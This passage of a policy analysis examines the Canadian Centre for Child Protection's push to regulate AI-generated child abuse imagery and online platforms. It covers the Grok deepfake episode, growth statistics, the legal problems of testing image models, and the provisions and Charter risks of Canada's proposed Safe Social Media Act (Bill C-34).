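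He came closest to demanding tests before release when he said "we need to look at the safety side" before the benefits, as people do with physical products. He didn't say who should do the testing or what a model would have to pass. A senator asked what should happen to models already trained on abuse images, and he answered that removing them all was a possibility but would be very difficult.

Some of C3P's allies are more specific. Thiel wanted legitimate websites to stop offering the older Stable Diffusion for download. The IWF wants independent audits before and after launch. NCMEC's *Briefly* recommends red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system produce harmful material.

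Richardson was most concrete about app stores. Teenagers who make fake nude pictures of classmates need only a phone and a "nudifying" app, he said. Apple and Google already prohibit these apps, but some get through under misleading descriptions, and he wants a regulator that can make the stores enforce their own rules. Enforcement would not affect a model on somebody's computer, but it could help in schools, where the people responsible may have no technical skill. Chloe Rourke of McGill University's law faculty similarly said in the House of Commons Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage's *Evidence* (2024) that open-source release had made it impossible to remove the technology completely, but that making the tools less accessible would reduce the number of attacks.

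### How fast the numbers are growing

C3P and the IWF both report growth in AI-generated abuse images, but their counts look quite different.

| Year | Explicit AI images of children flagged by C3P | Realistic AI abuse images assessed by the IWF | Realistic AI abuse videos assessed by the IWF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,000 | – | – |
| 2024 | 9,000 | about 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | 4,000 (January to March only) | 4,586 | 3,443 |

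C3P's counts for 2023 and 2024 match the 125 per cent increase it has reported. It also reported a 570 per cent increase from 2024 to 2025, which would mean about 60,000 images in 2025. That is hard to reconcile with the first-quarter count, which would give only 16,000 images over a full year at the same rate. Either the number rose sharply after March or the percentage measures something else. Richardson gave the senators no full-year figure, and he said C3P flagged only a fraction of what exists because its resources were limited.

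The IWF's total rose by only about 15 per cent in 2025, based on a 2024 figure derived from the two-year total in its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. Still images fell by about a third while videos rose sharply. The IWF thinks new open video models may have contributed, but cautions that its totals also depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports. The fall in still images reversed in 2026, when the IWF found more AI-generated images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025, according to its *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found*.

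Image counts also miss some changes in how people use the technology. Cybertip.ca has warned that extortionists increasingly make a fake sexual image from a teenager's profile picture instead of tricking the teenager into sending a real one (Desai, 2026, *AI is being used to make sexualized deepfakes of teens*).

### Grok, a service under its developer's control

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, runs on servers that xAI controls, so the company could monitor and restrict it in ways that are impossible with a downloaded model. On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI introduced a button that let users of X, Musk's social network, edit other people's pictures. Within days, users were making sexualised deepfakes (realistic fake images) of real people, including children.

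The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) gives several estimates of the scale of sexualised image generation by Grok. The nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. Another nonprofit, AI Forensics, analysed over 20,000 Grok images and found that 2 per cent showed people who looked 18 or younger. That sample was not limited to sexualised images, so the two results are not directly comparable. X said it had removed 126 posts after reports from Canadian users, and xAI said it had no reliable way to count such images on its separate Grok app and website. The Commissioner did not endorse any of the estimates but concluded that such images were present.

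The companies began investigating on 28 December and introduced their main restrictions on 8 and 14 January. In AI Forensics' samples, the share of images showing people in minimal clothing fell from over half to about a tenth by mid-January. This suggests that the restrictions worked quickly but incompletely, and that xAI could have prevented much of the harm by imposing them before it launched the button.

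C3P responded by calling for an online regulator like the one the government had proposed in 2024 (Karadeglija, 2026, *Sexual deepfakes on X show need for online regulator, advocates say*). Marcoux criticised many technology companies' "cavalier approach" to releasing AI tools. C3P later welcomed the regulator proposed in Bill C-34.

In June 2026 the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that X and xAI had broken federal privacy law by using people's personal information to make sexualised deepfakes without valid consent, and for a purpose a reasonable person would consider inappropriate. The companies argued that users were responsible for what they asked Grok to make. The Commissioner answered that the companies had developed the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially. This reasoning would be harder to apply to a developer who publishes a model and never handles the photographs people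 put into it.

The Commissioner recommended that the companies suspend the image tool until they could show their safeguards worked. The companies refused, but agreed to annual outside audits and regular monitoring. X said its measures had cut violations by about half, but gave no starting figure. The Commissioner left the complaint unresolved. Canadian privacy law did not allow the Commissioner to order the suspension or fine the companies, which supports C3P's argument for a stronger regulator.

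### The case for openness

Christoph Schuhmann, who founded LAION, told the Associated Press that he wanted to keep a few powerful companies from controlling AI. He thought it would be safer and fairer if researchers and the public could benefit. The IWF also accepts that open-source technology supports legitimate research.

C3P's own work provides another argument for openness. Richardson told the Senate committee that C3P could examine LAION-5B because it was an open dataset. Outsiders can't check data that companies keep secret, which may be no cleaner than LAION-5B.

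This is a better argument for opening datasets to inspection than for releasing models. A developer could let a hotline inspect its training data without letting everyone download the finished model. But inspection alone would not address Schuhmann's worry about concentrated power, and neither does Richardson's insistence that safety come first. The Grok affair gives that worry some support, since one company's decision made the editing tool available to everyone on X.

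### When testing a model could be a crime

The obvious way to test whether a model will produce abuse images is to prompt it for one, but if the model generates the image, the tester may have created CSAM. The British government said in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* that this legal liability prevented developers from testing their models.

In Britain, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes a power for ministers to authorise relevant organisations to possess image generators for appropriate purposes, such as testing what they can do. The IWF welcomed the plan and offered its services, but noted that companies still have no legal duty to test models before release or share the results. C3P does not appear to have proposed a similar defence for Canada, although developers might need one to show that their models are safe.

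The same Act makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI tool for generating child sexual abuse images. YJLC's *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* gave 29 June 2026 as the expected start date for the ban on possessing such models, but in August the official online text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) still marked the section for England and Wales as "prospective", or not yet in force. The offence appears to cover tools made or adapted for this purpose, so a developer who openly releases a general-purpose model would probably not commit it, even if others later used the model to make abuse images.

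## Demands for a duty of care, proactive detection and a regulator

In its 2021 report, which measured how slowly companies removed abuse images, C3P recommended that governments impose a duty of care backed by financial penalties and require proactive detection on platforms that carry users' content. It also recommended standards for harmful but lawful material, and rules for user reporting and removal.

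### What each demand would add to the 2011 law

Under a Canadian law in force since December 2011, an internet provider that is told of a web address where CSAM may be publicly available must report the address to Cybertip.ca. If the provider has reasonable grounds to believe that someone is using its service to commit a CSAM offence, it must notify the police and keep the related data for 21 days. The law expressly does not require providers to search for CSAM, so a company that never checks its servers and never receives a tip complies in full. The maximum fine for a company is $10,000 for a first offence and rises to $100,000 for repeat offences.

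A duty of care applies before anyone reports an image. The company has to work out how its service could foreseeably harm users, take reasonable steps to prevent that harm, and answer to a regulator for what it did. Compliance depends on whether its precautions were reasonable, so a company can breach the duty even if nobody ever reports an image and can meet it even if some images get through.

Mandatory detection is narrower and stricter. A platform would have to check uploads before anyone complains, at a minimum by comparing files with hotlines' lists of known images. Standards for lawful material would extend legal requirements to the wider class of images in the 2019 framework, such as a still of a clothed girl from the opening of an abuse video. Rules on reporting would deal with the confusing menus and demands for personal details that C3P found in 2020.

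### Messages from strangers

C3P also wants safety by design, which means building protections into a product before release instead of adding them after harm occurs. On its 2026 campaign page, C3P says that adults who want to harm children have "unsupervised and direct access" to them online at all hours. For example, on a service where any user can message any other, an unknown adult can reach a 13-year-old as easily as a classmate can, unless a parent finds and changes the right setting. A safer design would block messages from adult strangers to children's accounts by default and would not suggest those accounts to strangers.

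Removal notices do not help here because there is no image to hash when the first message arrives, and the child has already been harmed by the time an image exists.

### From Bill C-63 to Bill C-34

The federal government put many of these ideas into Bill C-63, the Online Harms Act, in February 2024. Large social media services would have had to reduce users' exposure to seven kinds of harmful content, add design features to protect children, and block CSAM and non-consensual intimate images within 24 hours. A new commission could have imposed penalties of up to 6 per cent of a company's global revenue. Much of the opposition was to the bill's tougher hate-crime sentences and its new process for hate-speech complaints. The government announced in December 2024 that it would split the bill, but the bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

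Bill C-16, which the government introduced in December 2025, dealt mainly with criminal law. It proposed to extend the offence of sharing intimate images without consent to realistic sexual deepfakes, and it revived C-63's plan to tighten the 2011 reporting law. Canadian criminal law already covered most sexual deepfakes of children, so extending the offence mattered more for adults. The extended offence would apply to people who share such images, not to the companies whose tools make them.

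The government returned to regulating companies with Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. Marc Miller, the minister of Canadian identity and culture, introduced it on 10 June 2026, according to the Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026). The bill, which is not yet law, would enact a Digital Safety Act and set up a Digital Safety Commission to enforce it. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on 5 December that the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so Miller can largely decide which amendments succeed, but the bill must still pass the Senate.

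| C3P's concern | What C-34 would do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Make social media and chatbot operators take adequate measures against harmful content, and make all regulated services add child-protection features | Met in outline |
| Proactive detection | Impose no duty to search, but allow regulations that make services block abuse material at upload | Partly met |
| Harmful but lawful images | Extend removal to excerpts of abuse recordings and to non-sexual cruelty | Mostly met |
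| User reporting and removal | Require flagging tools, set a 24-hour limit and let people complain to the Commission | Met for regulated social media |
| Regulator | Create a Commission that can inspect companies and issue orders | Met |
| Penalties | Allow penalties of up to $10 million or 3 per cent of global revenue, and higher fines for the worst offences | Met |
| AI chatbots | Give large chatbot services their own safety duties | Met |
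| Image generators | Reach those inside a regulated chatbot or social network, and others only if regulations add them | Partly met |
| Openly released models | Impose no duty on a developer for copies that other people run | Absent |

The bill's lack of detail is a limitation. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)*, a law firm's summary, describes the scope of the obligations as largely unknown because the bill leaves so much to regulations. For instance, the regulations will determine which design features are required. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, reports that one MP defended this by claiming that a bill covering every issue would run to 1,500 pages. Emily Laidlaw of the University of Calgary suggested a more modest fix to the heritage committee. She wants the bill to require companies' safety plans to address addictive design,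 recommender systems, content moderation and "interactive safeguards".

The Canadian Bar Association's submission, *The Safe Social Media Act falls short on kids’ online safety*, also calls for amendments to protect children's distinct rights. This differs from the argument that the bill restricts adults too much, and C3P could accept the association's criticism and still support the bill.

For the most serious offences under C-34, DLA Piper puts the maximum fine at $20 million or 5 per cent of global revenue. The bill's penalties are lower than those in C-63, which would have allowed twice the percentage of revenue, but far higher than any in the 2011 law.

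### Which images and which companies

C3P got most of what it wanted in the bill's definitions. At first reading, the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) creates a category called "content that sexually victimizes a child or revictimizes a survivor". It includes any excerpt from a recording of explicit sexual activity involving a child, if it is reasonable to suspect that sharing the excerpt perpetuates harm to the person shown. This would cover the still of the girl in the dress. "Reasonable to suspect" is also easier to meet than the "more likely than not" standard that C3P proposed in 2019.

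The category includes cruel or degrading violence against children, sexual or not, and posts that could reveal that a particular person appears in abuse material. Such posts fall outside the framework's three classes, and including them addresses survivors' fear of being recognised. But the definition does not clearly cover an ordinary photograph of a clothed child posted in a sexualised context, although C3P wanted such pictures removed as well.

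There are exceptions for legitimate purposes connected with justice, science, medicine, education or art. Journalism is not on that list, although it is on the bill's list of exceptions for terrorist content. A news report showing a soldier beating a child might qualify as educational, but only if the platform agreed. Parliament could fix this by adding the word "journalism" to the list.

The removal duty is also limited geographically. A platform must make the material inaccessible "to persons in Canada", so it could comply by hiding an image from Canadian users and leaving it up for everyone else. Project Arachnid sends notices asking platforms to remove the file entirely.

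The bill also fits the platforms in C3P's 2020 review better than the hosts in its 2021 audit. It covers social media services above a user threshold that regulations will set, and the government can add smaller ones that pose a significant risk. But a service counts as social media only if its primary purpose is communication among users. A company that rents out servers does not meet that definition, and an obscure file host may not either.

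Other websites and apps come under the bill only if the Commission finds that their category poses a significant risk to children and the government then makes a regulation. They would then have duties to protect children and be transparent, but no 24-hour removal duty. The bill excludes search engines from this group, along with sites whose main purpose is selling or listing goods and services. That wording probably excludes app stores too, although Richardson had wanted a regulator to police them over "nudifying" apps.

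To count as an AI chatbot service under the bill, a service must be available online, converse in natural language and be able to simulate a sustained human-like relationship. Grok would almost certainly qualify if it met the user threshold, and xAI would then have to reduce the risk that it produces sexual images of children. The Government of Canada's official summary, *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, says chatbot operators must also have emergency measures for users in crisis. A nudifying app that can't converse doesn't meet the chatbot definition, so covering it would require the slower regulatory route. If someone runs a downloaded model at home, the Commission has no online service to regulate.

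### The 2026 campaign and what its figures measure

C3P is campaigning for the bill despite these gaps. Its website has a sample letter to MPs and videos of mothers whose children were victims, including two whose sons died by suicide after sextortion, in which someone threatens to share a sexual image unless the person in it pays or sends more. C3P received about 30,000 reports from the public in 2025. Nearly 3,000 were about sextortion, up from 460 in 2020. Reports of luring, in which an adult contacts a child online for a sexual purpose, had quadrupled since 2020. C3P's support staff handled nearly 4,000 requests from survivors, young people and parents.

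These numbers justify more help for victims, but they don't measure how common the crimes are. The number of reports also depends on how many victims or parents recognise what has happened and contact Cybertip.ca instead of the police, the platform or nobody. Sextortion reports rose roughly sixfold, which could happen if incidents doubled and the share reported tripled, or if incidents tripled and the share reported doubled. News coverage of suicides and C3P's own publicity should increase reporting, and several people may report the same incident. Asking a random sample of teenagers the same questions every few years would give a better measure of the trend.

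A more awkward problem with using these figures to argue for C-34 is that luring and sextortion happen largely in private messages, and the bill exempts private messaging on social media and other online services from all its duties. The Act would cover a teenager's private conversation with a chatbot but not the same teenager's private conversation with a stranger on Instagram.

### Scanning and encryption

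The exemption keeps the bill out of the hardest dispute about detection. To find abuse images in private messages, a company has to check everybody's messages, and nearly all of them are innocent. Hash matching is the least intrusive method, but it can't find new images or attempts at grooming. Finding those takes a classifier, which can only guess, so even a small error rate matters a great deal. Suppose people send 100 million images a day and 100 of them show abuse. A classifier that catches 90 of those but wrongly flags one innocent image in a thousand would also flag about 100,000 innocent ones. Fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct, and somebody would have to look at the flagged private pictures to find out which.

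End-to-end encryption prevents even hash matching on the company's servers, because only the sender's and recipient's devices can read the message. C3P has criticised companies for extending it to services that children use. One proposed solution is to check images on the phone before they are encrypted. Apple announced a system in 2021 that would have checked photographs on their way to its cloud storage, then dropped it the following year. Security researchers had objected that a government could demand that the system also search for other banned pictures, such as political ones, and that users would have no way of knowing.

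Supporters of scanning reply that phones and email services already check for viruses and spam without destroying anyone's privacy. That seems a fair answer to people who object to all automated checking, but it is much less convincing on who controls the list of abuse images, because hotlines cannot publish it for public inspection.

But the bill exempts more than the privacy argument requires. A company can block adult strangers from messaging children by default without reading or decrypting any messages. It needs to know roughly how old its users are and who is already connected to whom. An amendment that exempted only the content of private messages, instead of the whole feature, would protect encryption and still give C3P some of the safety by design it wants.

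The bill lets the Commission require technology that blocks abuse material at upload on the public parts of a service. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* stresses that companies would have no general duty to monitor content proactively. If the Commission never uses its power, detection will remain as voluntary as it is now. If it does, hash matching should work well for known abuse recordings, but it cannot determine whether someone has posted an excerpt for a legitimate purpose.

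### Wrongful removal

Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), another law firm's guide, confirms the 24-hour limit for taking down CSAM and intimate images shared without consent. A moderator who cannot tell whether the person in an image is 17 or 19 has very little time to find out, and the possible penalties give the company a reason to remove it. MediaPolicy.ca describes critics making a similar argument about hate speech, but the argument is stronger for these images because the bill requires companies to remove them and does not require anyone to remove hate speech.

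The government replies that compulsory removal applies to only two categories of content, and that the Act does not require anything that unreasonably or disproportionately limits expression. But a law that does not require excessive removal may still leave companies free to remove too much as a precaution. OpenMedia, a digital rights group, has a more useful suggestion. Schuler reports in *OpenMedia to CHPC* that it asked the heritage committee to build rights protection into the safety plans that companies must submit, and to strengthen the Commission's independence.

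C-34 is nevertheless fairer than C3P's 2019 framework on this point. It lets people make representations about disputed content and ask for reconsideration, whereas the framework accepted only proof of age.

### The under-16 account ban and the Charter

C-34 would require social media services that the government names in regulations to use age checks to stop anyone under 16 from having an account. This requirement is the most disputed part of C-34, and it was not among C3P's recommendations in 2021. The Commission could exempt a service that has adequate safeguards for children.

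The heritage committee had not asked for this either. *The Wrong Ban* (Geist, 2026) points out that the committee's June 2026 report recommended a duty of care, a regulator and safety by design. The report also backed a ban on targeted advertising to children but did not recommend banning their accounts, and the government did the opposite on both.

MediaPolicy.ca expects platforms to clear most adults based on their past activity, but anyone who seems close to 16 may have to show photo identification or submit to a face scan. LeBrun (2026) reports in *Mark Carney’s Plan to Check Ages of Social Media Users* that advocacy groups warn of "significant harms" to vulnerable communities. The bill partly addresses privacy concerns by requiring companies to use the data only to check age and then destroy it. The data could still be breached before it is destroyed, and the requirement doesn't help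 people who lack suitable identification.

For C3P's purposes, the ban has one advantage over the duty of care, because a 14-year-old without an account cannot receive a stranger's private messages on that service. The Commission can also attach conditions to an exemption, so it might be able to require safer messaging in return, though a company would surely argue that the private-messaging exemption rules this out. The ban would not protect 16- and 17-year-olds.

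The ban may be the part of the bill most open to a challenge under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The justice minister must publish an analysis of how every government bill affects Charter rights. The analysis for C-34, the Department of Justice's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists freedom of expression, liberty, protection from unreasonable search, the rights of people charged with offences, and equality. It says that Parliament may limit these rights if it can show that the limits are reasonable and justified. It also says that it is not a legal opinion.

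Mandatory detection raises concerns about unreasonable search, because a company that scans files to comply with a regulation looks more like an agent of the state than one that scans by choice. The government would have a strong case for checking public uploads against a list of known abuse images, but checking everyone's private messages would be much harder to justify.

The government should find it easy to justify removing recordings of child abuse as a limit on free expression. But an account ban also stops teenagers from posting about politics or talking to friends, and a court could ask why the safety duties in the same bill would not be enough. MediaPolicy.ca notes that a free-expression challenge defeated a similar ban in France. The government's best answer is that a service that protects children properly can get an exemption and keep its young users. But the ban could start before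 the Commission is ready to grant any exemptions, so Laidlaw advised MPs to delay it until the Commission can assess companies' safety plans.
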